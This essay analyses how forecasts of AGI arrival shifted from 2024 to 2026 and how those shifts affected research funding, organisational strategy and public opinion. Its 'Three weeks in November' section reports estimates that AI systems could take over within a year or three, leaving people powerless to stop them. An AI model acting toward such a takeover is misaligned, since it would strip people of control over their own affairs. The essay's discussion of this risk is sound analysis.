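In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness", in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated how much effective compute had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and expected a similar increase over the next four years. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", which meant removing limits such as models' inability to use tools properly or think for long before answering. He thought these limits made existing models seem less capable than they were.

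*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* calls Aschenbrenner's essay "extremely dubious" and criticizes its "made-up graphs". It also warns that believers could use hobbling to excuse any failure, by saying that a disappointing model is really a powerful one that somebody is holding back. They could do this, but Aschenbrenner had named the improvements to watch for. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, which was much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. Most of the trends he described were already public, but he joined them into one story and told it as someone who had worked inside OpenAI.

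In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues opened *AI 2027* by pointing out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Reasoning models such as o1 gave outsiders some evidence for these dates. The leaders also hinted at what they could see inside their companies, which outsiders had to take on trust. Some gave very specific dates. When asked at the end of August 2025 whether Anthropic still stood by its date, its co-founder Jack Clark said that things were "pretty well on track" for someone to be able to build powerful AI by the end of 2026.

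Because the predicted dates were so close, people judged the forecasts by the next product. If AGI was two years away, the next big release should show most of the progress needed to reach it.

### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within about a month, the New York Times published an essay by Gary Marcus titled "The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking". Marcus wrote that the model had failed some simple mathematics questions, still made things up, and had convinced nobody that it was AGI. He took this as decisive evidence that building bigger models was no longer paying off, and he wanted governments to rethink policies based on inflated expectations. He wrote that the chance of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote.

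Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on Twitter that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". People sometimes report this as "disproven", the word Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) used in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's view now seemed to be an official White House position, and added that David Sacks, who led AI policy there, often claimed that everyone's models were about equally good and had stopped improving. Krishnan's tweet was not a formal policy statement, but two senior officials were saying much the same thing.

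Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 and that the model was only a small improvement on o3. But he pointed out that GPT-5 was about as far ahead of GPT-4 on tests as GPT-4 had been ahead of GPT-3. The earlier jump had felt larger because OpenAI released little between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its rivals released their own models, so users had already got used to most of the improvement. One commentator, Prinz, joked that AGI had been "proven wrong" by OpenAI's choice of which model to call GPT-5. OpenAI could have given the name to o3 four months earlier, or waited four months and given it to the model that had just won Olympiad gold.

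That gold medal is the best evidence that the tone no longer matched the facts. In July, AI had done something that experts in 2022 had given an 8.6% chance, yet by September it was common to think that progress had stalled. As with ChatGPT, people judged AI by what they could try. The gold-medal model was an unreleased experiment, while anyone could type a riddle into GPT-5 and post the wrong answer.

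Marcus had a better argument about scale. Critics told him that GPT-5 was probably smaller than OpenAI's previous large model, GPT-4.5, so it could hardly show that making models bigger had stopped improving them. He replied that a company with billions of dollars would have built a bigger model unless it knew that scaling had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI's choice is some evidence that increasing size alone had become a poor use of money. Mowshowitz answered that the company was using its computing power for reasoning and for serving more users because these brought better returns at that point. If so, companies could still improve AI but had changed how they did it.

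Forecasts did move later in 2025, though by less than the headlines suggested. AI Futures Project records that Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April to the end of 2029 in August and about 2030 in November. The Metaculus median slipped from 2030 to 2033 over the year. A simple calculation shows how much a slip like that should matter. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes, and the median is m years away, the chance that it arrives within t years is

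1 − 2^(−t/m).

| Median | Chance within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 years away | 16% | 35% | 58% |

The second row would justify somewhat less hurry than the first, but neither it nor Marcus's own forecast would justify calling near-term AGI "proven wrong". When someone on Twitter suggested that AGI was 4 to 15 years away, Marcus answered that they might agree on 8 to 15, though 4 seemed "awfully unlikely". Eight years is a short forecast by the usual ten-year standard. His essay gave no range, and few readers can have guessed that he might accept AGI by 2033.

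Mowshowitz's comparisons were less careful than his account of the trend. He compared the sceptics to someone in 1911 mocking a 1906 warning that a great war was becoming more likely. The example works only because we know that war came in 1914. Many warnings never come true, and each quiet year should lower one's confidence in them a little. Mowshowitz was willing to agree with Krishnan if "imminent" meant within the next six months or perhaps a year, so much of their disagreement was over the meaning of that word.

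Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggested caring less about the median forecast. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, he argued that medians of 6 and 15 years call for much the same preparations, and that plans should change in response to the chance of very short timelines. For example, strategy should change substantially if the chance of fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. GPT-5 had not changed the odds by nearly that much in either direction.

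### Karpathy and the bubble

The gloom lasted into the autumn. In October the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that really useful AI agents were about a decade away. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* notes that other prominent researchers had said similar things, and suggests that Karpathy's remark drew attention because the believers listened to him. That seems right, and it means the remark shifted opinion almost entirely because of who made it. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on LessWrong, expresses amazement that the mood could shift so far "when objectively nothing has happened". It adds that Sam Altman had also seemed to have about ten years in mind, but had presented ten years as hardly any time at all.

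The forum post's main prediction was that AI companies were very probably in a bubble, meaning that investors were paying far more than future profits could justify. Its author hoped that effective altruists would reconsider their belief in imminent AGI when the bubble burst. Some of the post's support was substantial, including a calculation by Toby Ord that another jump as large as the one between GPT generations would take a million times as much computation if made by scaling up the training method behind reasoning models. The post's claim that generative AI could do little of practical value for businesses has held up badly, since OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue within eight months.

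In a footnote, the author noted that the median forecast had slipped by three years in one year, and that at this rate it would reach 2057 by 2033. They called this extrapolation ridiculous, and the trend did reverse a few months later.

A fall in share prices may not mean that AI has stopped improving, because investors can overpay for a technology that works and sell its shares while it improves. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that share prices fell so far in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to get Jensen Huang reinstated as head of Nvidia. That same month, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI sharply earlier.

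### Coding agents and mathematics

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, changed specialists' minds first. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that he had nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. This was a change worth acting on by the standard he had proposed after GPT-5. He wrote that the agents were strongest at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. By the end of 2026, he expected them to complete half of such tasks even when the tasks would take a person years.

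AI's results in mathematics reached a wider audience. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, and in November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had once used the hypothesis as their example of a problem that was probably not close to being solved. Anthropic then cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mowshowitz reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's thoughts on these results amounted to "HOLY SHIT" repeated four times.

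A proof is an unusual kind of evidence because, when a computer can check each step, nobody has to trust Anthropic or a panel of experts. It changed the minds of people who had resisted every earlier argument. It is still difficult to decide what a proof implies about jobs where nothing checks the answer.

Several people, including Todd in his October scorecard, admitted that they had underestimated AI. In September the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed the mathematics on Patel's podcast, and Patel (2026) used Brown's words as the motto of the episode, *Noam Brown*: "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI."

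Patel's own reversal got more attention, because he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models lacked the basic ability to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He argues that AI improves fastest where it can check its own work, and that it can do so in much of AI research. His forecast probably moved by only about four or five years, but that put him on the other side of a public argument.

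In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied to a reader who used AI every day at work, saw nothing of the kind, and asked whether Patel had a real job where he used it daily too. He answered partly by citing his record as a sceptic, which is a good reply to a charge of gullibility but doesn't explain what the reader was seeing at work.

### Three weeks in November

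On 5 November, METR published its finding, based on three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Four days later Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, began three evenings of public lectures in Toronto, hosted by Hinton. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

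He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, passes on Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, there was a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. These figures are compatible. If a takeover would need such a system, they imply that the system, once built, would have about a 30% chance of taking over that year (0.10 / 0.33). Part of the gap may also come from the chance that somebody slows development, since the 1 in 3 figure assumes no slowdown.

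How reporters described Christiano affected how his warning sounded. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, accurately called him a former OpenAI researcher. Constantin's headline used his position on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, which he had just joined. Warnings from former employees are familiar, but when a board member says that AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now", a listener has more reason to think he means it, because he is arguing against his own organisation's business.

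Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. His change of mind had made news in 2023, but by 2026 people expected him to be worried, and the headlines focused on Christiano instead.

In the same weeks, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Patel published his essay. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global emergencies, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reported the wave of revisions in *‘I was seriously wrong’* for Defense One, a news site read in the US military.

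These people's views were not independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for their change, and Patel cites it as well. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of his essay, and Christiano appeared on Patel's podcast. Suppose a listener gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance. If three experts each had separate evidence strong enough to double her odds, her estimate should rise to 67%, but if all three relied on the same report, her odds should double only once, to 33%. The right answer is somewhere between, because Patel also relied on the mathematics and Christiano on several months of alarming developments. Mowshowitz thought many of the revisions were overdue. If he is right, the revisions in November are a poor guide to how much the evidence had changed that month.

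### Who still expects AGI later

Karthik Tadepalli is one of the few people who have announced a move in the other direction. He says people with long forecasts mostly expect a bottleneck after AI research is automated, such as difficulty collecting data on other kinds of work. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to be sure.

Williams argues that claims of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. In his title, he calls the "crazy AI people" directionally correct, but a responsible sceptic can still dispute the speed. Most current dissent is about speed. Marcus offered in August 2026 to bet against Elon Musk's date of 2027, but a year earlier he had written that anyone who thinks AGI is impossible is wrong.

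Ege Erdil is the clearest example of how far the argument has moved. He debated Kokotajlo in late November, and in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) was surprised by how much they agreed. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought either number was high enough for society to need a serious plan. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which makes him a prominent forecaster with long timelines, though his 20% would have sounded alarmist at the conference panel Yudkowsky attended before 2017. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

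## Effects on research funding and priorities

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different chances of superhuman AI before 2029, yet both thought society needed a serious plan. Funding decisions, too, often stay the same when forecasts change, because a new forecast matters to a decision only if it changes which option looks best. When early dates become respectable, a funder may talk about AGI differently but keep the same budget.

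### A choice between two projects

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. The fast one is worth 3 if AGI arrives within five years and 1 otherwise. The slow one is worth 0 if AGI arrives within five years, because nobody will have finished it, and 4 otherwise. If p is the chance of AGI within five years, the expected values are

fast: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

slow: 0p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p.

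The projects tie when p is 0.5.

| Chance of AGI within five years | Fast project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The funder should still pay for the slow project if experts' estimate of the chance of early AGI doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but not if it rises by the same amount again, to 0.6.

A rise in expert forecasts may also leave a funder's choice unchanged. If the fast project might prevent a disaster and is worth 30 when AGI arrives early, the two projects tie at only a 9% chance of early AGI. A funder who puts that chance at 10% already prefers the fast project, and will still prefer it if experts later say 50%. A grantmaker's median forecast is therefore a poor guide to what it funds. Real funders also split their money among many projects, each favored above a different probability, so their spending may change more gradually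 than this example suggests.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

The most detailed argument about whether respectable opinion steered funding concerns Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. That December, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers to correct a history he had been telling people in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, especially those in Oxford, had expected AGI too late and underrated its danger. He also believed that these views had controlled funding and that their holders had promoted them over views he considered saner. His main examples were Cotra's Biological Anchors report and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that his institute's chances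 of a grant would depend on roughly the views in these two reports.

Yudkowsky thought the staff were earnest but had ended up with whatever opinions would draw the fewest contemptuous looks from the people they cared about, without realising how hard this is to avoid. He wanted only evidence from before ChatGPT, because afterwards nobody lost much standing by giving an early date. He has a stake in the answer, since his institute wanted the money. Several of the people who replied also had a stake, since they had worked for Open Philanthropy or taken its grants.

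*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* was roughly right about the organisation's timelines. In the discussion on LessWrong, a researcher with some inside knowledge agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of its view around 2020. A long reply, evidently by Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, quoted his 2021 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2060. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031.

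The charge doesn't fit the evidence from Oxford well. Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had asked eight staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle forecast was only 17 years away. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy were also saying 10 to 20 years at the time. Ord's numbers are better evidence than MacAskill's memory because Ord read them from the original curves. But the eight staff did not control Open Philanthropy's grants, and they took no social risk by drawing curves their colleagues couldn't see. Yudkowsky's theory predicts a gap like the one between 2034 in private and about 2050 in the best-known public report, although different people produced the two dates.

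Some participants objected to calling the later date an error. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, and he still considered 2050 reasonable for that. Another participant noted that Yudkowsky had bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and thought Cotra's forecast would look better than Yudkowsky's if AI capable of killing everyone arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly told Cotra that neither of them knew.

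### Did approval set the date?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers. By this account, they wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous.

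The participant couldn't identify the speakers or give details, so this is one person's memory, seven years later, of an event that outsiders can't check. If the memory is accurate, Open Philanthropy's public forecasts may have been later than those of some people it listened to. But the speakers wanted secrecy because they might hasten AGI, whereas Yudkowsky's theory is about embarrassment. The participant wished people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't state openly. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It hides the text but lets its author prove later what it was.

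There is better evidence that Open Philanthropy worried about how a grant to Yudkowsky's institute would look. A participant had heard a rumour that academics dismissed the institute as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. The participant also described a published explanation of the grant. By this account, Open Philanthropy could have justified anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. The institute may therefore have received up to $1 million less because of how the grant would look. However, the concern was about endorsing a particular group, and a funder could have had it regardless of when it expected AGI.

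Wanting to please friends can also push a forecast earlier. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that his forecast drew on many undocumented conversations. He had discussed the technical questions most with three close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers. Amodei now runs Anthropic and has given some of the earliest AGI forecasts. Someone who wanted Amodei's approval would have had little reason to forecast AGI as late as 2050.

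Participants also argued over the successor to Cotra's model. The successor gave earlier dates, and Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out. A cynic might say that Open Philanthropy held the report back until early dates were safe to publish. One participant thought this absurd, because a large, badly run organisation could not notice a change in mood, rethink its strategy and get a polished report past its communications staff in two months. Someone who had worked on the report said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. This shows that people inside Open Philanthropy were working on earlier dates while such dates were still unusual, but the finished report could still have been held back. The ordinary explanation for the delay is that Open Philanthropy put its reports through a long expert review,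 and dated records of that review would settle the matter.

### The essay contest

Yudkowsky's most checkable evidence was the results of a contest for essays that might change Open Philanthropy's mind about AI. He said that every prize had "predictably" gone to critics who thought AGI was further away or less dangerous than Open Philanthropy did. Entrants were asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2070. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft reports 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish won $50,000 for arguing that interest rates showed no sign of AGI. The other five winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous than many people feared. Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament,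 in which superforecasters had been very doubtful about early AGI.

Yudkowsky is right that no prize went to an argument for earlier or more dangerous AI, though most of the money went to essays about risk and only one winning essay was about when AGI would arrive. How strongly this suggests bias depends on how the submissions divided, which Schukraft doesn't say. If half the essays argued that AGI would come later or be safer, and the judges ignored which side an essay took, all six winners would be on that side only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). If 80% of the essays did, it would happen 26% of the time. A funder known for worrying about AI should expect most challengers to tell it to worry less, and the judges said they had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

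The timing is also a problem for Yudkowsky. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) described the plan nine days before ChatGPT came out, but the judges chose the winners in 2023. By Yudkowsky's own rule, their decision is weak evidence about the earlier period.

Yudkowsky suspected that professional forecasters, too, had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Open Philanthropy had not funded the 2022 tournament, but two months after it ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute's later research. The superforecasters also expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did, so they would have had to give earlier dates to flatter it. Yudkowsky replied that the funder might secretly have wanted disagreement in the cautious direction. Another participant in the discussion said it could just as easily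 have wanted forecasts more extreme than its own, to make itself look moderate. Yudkowsky then accepted that the superforecasters might just have been worse at predicting AI than he had thought.

### Where the money went

Yudkowsky had asked for evidence that anyone expecting earlier AGI had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. The best answer comes from Karnofsky, who wrote in May 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He said that without this belief, AI risk would probably still be a focus area for Open Philanthropy but would not get such high priority. He was not answering a critic, and his statement ties the organisation's spending to the early part of his forecast. His opinion also mattered more than an average of the staff's would have. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky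 (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given great weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers.

In the 2025 discussion, a participant said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money was probably aimed at cases in which AGI arrived in less than 30 years and the danger was above 10%. Many staff thought those cases were easier to influence. The participant called this "my sense" and gave no list of grants. A participant who appears to be Karnofsky replied that he had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if AGI were ten, five or three years away. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit losses but doesn't need a full forecast of its price.

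He also thought the people who forecast the earliest dates for AGI had often given poor advice. Many of them wanted more money for technical research on controlling AI and less for policy, and some seemed to want grants made as fast as possible. He wrote that even if he knew AGI was a year away, he would not wish Open Philanthropy had done more of this.

None of this impressed Yudkowsky. He had already compared such statements to those of a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week, while someone else shouts at the passengers to get to the lifeboats. He thought that a funder who says AGI is probably far off and probably survivable, but offers money for papers just in case, gets papers that do more harm than good. His opponent replied that, if so, the evidence Yudkowsky had requested could not have changed his mind.

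That reply seems fair. Yudkowsky had asked whether the possibility of early AGI influenced funding, and the 2016 statement shows that it did. He may still be right about how well the money was spent. A funder that gave early AGI a 50% chance might have paid for public warnings as well as research papers. But the researcher who had confirmed the 30-year median didn't remember many such projects being ready for funding in 2020.

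*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024), based on a few hours spent going through Open Philanthropy's grant database, counted $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024 up to late October. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of that. Funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million during the two years in which forecasts of near-term AGI became respectable.

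Total funding fell, though it should have risen if respectability simply brought money. The fall doesn't show that respectability has no effect, because one large grant can distort a year's figure and Open Philanthropy may have moved money to policy work, which this count leaves out. The share going to evaluations might be a response to earlier forecast dates for AGI, since people can test today's models quickly, or to having much better models to test. A stronger analysis would sort grants by how soon the work was meant to produce results and compare funders who changed their forecasts with funders who didn't. Counts of published papers would be no easier to interpret, because a new chatbot gives researchers something to study whatever they believe about AGI.

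### 80,000 Hours changes course

Some organisations say that a forecast changed their plans. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025), the careers charity announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI because companies might plausibly develop it by 2030. Its staff mostly took AGI to mean AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

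In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the charity 80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would set a much higher bar for new articles and podcasts on other subjects. It would keep its old material online and continue advertising some jobs outside AI. It acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and hoped that someone would start a separate careers service for fields such as nuclear security.

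The charity had already ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but the earlier date made its staff willing to give up more of their other work. Their other reasons included the chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place and the small amount of work being done on the risks. All of these reasons favored the same decision, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the date.

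After January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" on the page with "AGI within the next decade". It says in a footnote that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept its strategy of concentrating on AI. This is reasonable if the case for that strategy is as good with AGI arriving in 2033 as in 2029, but it is now harder to see what forecast would reverse the decision. One reader had asked for a promise to return to broader work if, for example, AI models failed a named test by 2030. The charity said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and would need fairly strong reasons to change it.

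### Planning for early or late AGI

People who focus on early AGI don't have to think it likely, since their work may be worth more if few others have had time to prepare. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a planner multiplies the probability of each date by how much good the work would do if AGI arrived then. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, work aimed at that period is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good as work aimed at later dates. Forethought doubts that early dates have such a clear advantage.

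In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. He used to think he had no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have a real effect. But he gives transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for the chance of early AGI. The essay gives several examples of slow work that succeeded, including AI governance. Ten years ago Ord had to ask Allan Dafoe what the term meant, and hundreds of people now work in the field.

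Ord's examples are all successes, and there must be many slow projects that came to nothing. His 80% figure also depends on his forecast. On a forecast like Kokotajlo's, with a median about four years away, the same book would keep less than half its value. It could still be the right project if the author's next-best option were worth a third as much. Ord also wants governments and universities to prepare more for early AGI, so he doesn't think everyone is too focused on it.

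A reader of Forethought's essay replied that work aimed at early AGI is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less often useful if it comes early. In the two-project example, this would make the fast project worth more if AGI comes late. If that value is 2 instead of 1, the projects tie at a 40% chance of early AGI instead of 50%.

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes the opposite correction. AI systems may soon be able to do research, and could continue work that people left unfinished. An incomplete plan written by people would also leave less to the AI's own judgement. If this makes the slow project worth 1 instead of 0 when AGI comes early, the break-even probability of early AGI rises to 60%. If both corrections are right, it returns to 50%. The argument for slow research assumes that people could trust an AI to continue it, which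 is one of the things such research is supposed to find out.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also works on reducing the risk from AI, thinks the field fairly strongly overemphasises plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, he disputes how likely that is, arguing that a powerful mind requires many ideas nobody has yet had and that AI did poorly at truly new tasks. The second point is much weaker now that AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. But his complaint about priorities doesn't depend on that point, since anyone who thinks there is a fair chance of AGI arriving late has a reason to fund some slow work.

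Demski put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. He admitted that his forecast had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently, an influence that most people probably notice less than he does. After talking to Benson-Tilsen, he expected superintelligence to take decades, and after talking to Kokotajlo, he expected it to take less than ten years. If he had been choosing between the fast and slow projects, his choice could have depended on whom he had talked to that week.

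### Forecasts that bring AGI closer

A forecast can also affect the date it predicts. If investors hear that AGI is near and spend more on chips and researchers, AGI may arrive sooner. The participant remembered this worry from the 2018 talk.

The simplified version of Cotra's model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a single doubling of it, on top of the trend, brings AGI forward by

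log(2) / log(10.7) ≈ 0.29 years,

or three and a half months. A forecaster would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to cause even that. A lasting change in growth matters more. If growth were a fifth higher every year, the 12-year wait would shorten by about ten months. One forecaster is unlikely to have such an effect, but a whole industry's belief in early AGI might.

Investors began funding AGI work while most researchers still thought AGI was far off. In 2016, the typical researcher in Grace's survey thought it was decades away. By then, as Karnofsky noted that year, Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. Well-funded believers can start an AI company while most of the field disagrees with them, so silence about early forecasts in 2018 might have kept some newcomers away but could have done little about the people already building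 AGI. Silence would also have led funders who relied on public forecasts to plan for later dates than some well-informed people privately expected. There is even less to gain from silence now that AI companies announce early dates themselves.

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can delay it by frightening people into slowing down. The *AI 2027* team called for a pause in the same November 2026 update that predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If companies took that advice, the prediction might turn out wrong because it had persuaded them to pause.

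That autumn's revisions also make it hard to say why an AI company changed its plans. METR had gathered its evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic, whose managers could have seen the same thing without any outside forecast. If a company delayed a model in November, it might have been reacting to the forecasts, its own results, a security problem or the prospect of regulation. A public statement that it was worried about the pace of AI would fit several of these. If minutes or emails showed that managers had chosen the delay before the forecasts came out, the forecasts could not have caused it.

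## Effects on public attention and policy

Researchers can study the public's reaction to forecasts more directly than they can study a company's, because they can show different forecasts to different people and compare the answers. Pollsters have also asked Americans about AI many times since 2025. Many people say they are worried about advanced AI, but very few rank it above other problems.

### What the public expects

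The American public expected human-level AI sooner than most researchers, who thought it was decades away. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report, the public gave it a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. The median forecast among researchers in Grace's 2016 survey was 2061. The two surveys defined high-level machine intelligence differently, but GovAI doubted that this explained the gap. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than the rest of the public, but still expected it sooner than the researchers did.

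In autumn 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants limits on advanced AI. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

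The questionnaire may have encouraged respondents to give early dates. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces what they read before giving a date, including that several companies were working on expert-level AI and that, according to many researchers, superhuman AI might follow within months or even weeks. Respondents didn't simply accept what they read, since few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

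In a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo about three weeks later, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", as Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports. That 61% and the 49% in the earlier poll who expected superhuman AI within five years add up to 110%, so if both polls are accurate, at least a tenth of Americans would have given both answers. Many people probably had no settled opinion and were swayed by the wording of the question, much as AI researchers seem to have been when asked about "tasks" or "occupations".

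The public also expects some specific achievements later than experts do. On the Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public therefore can't be described simply as ahead of the experts or behind them. Someone who has used a chatbot may agree that it is as clever as an expert and still doubt that it could do a day's work unsupervised.

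### Worry without priority

Polls that measure only whether people are worried about AI make it look like a more important political issue than it is. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those surveyed thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

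About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else who ranked AI highly. Rounding makes this comparison imprecise, but people who say that AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. They may still care about AI, since someone can be worried about it and more worried about rent and medical bills. But it's hard to believe that most of them hold this opinion the way Yudkowsky does.

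Public concern hasn't closely followed the forecasts of people who work on AI. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Concern fell between 2023 and 2025, while early AGI was becoming a respectable subject among specialists.

A week before the November 2026 midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This opposition could affect an election if candidates disagreed on the issue and voters cared enough to vote on it, but opposition alone doesn't show that voters cared that much.

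### Early dates in the general news

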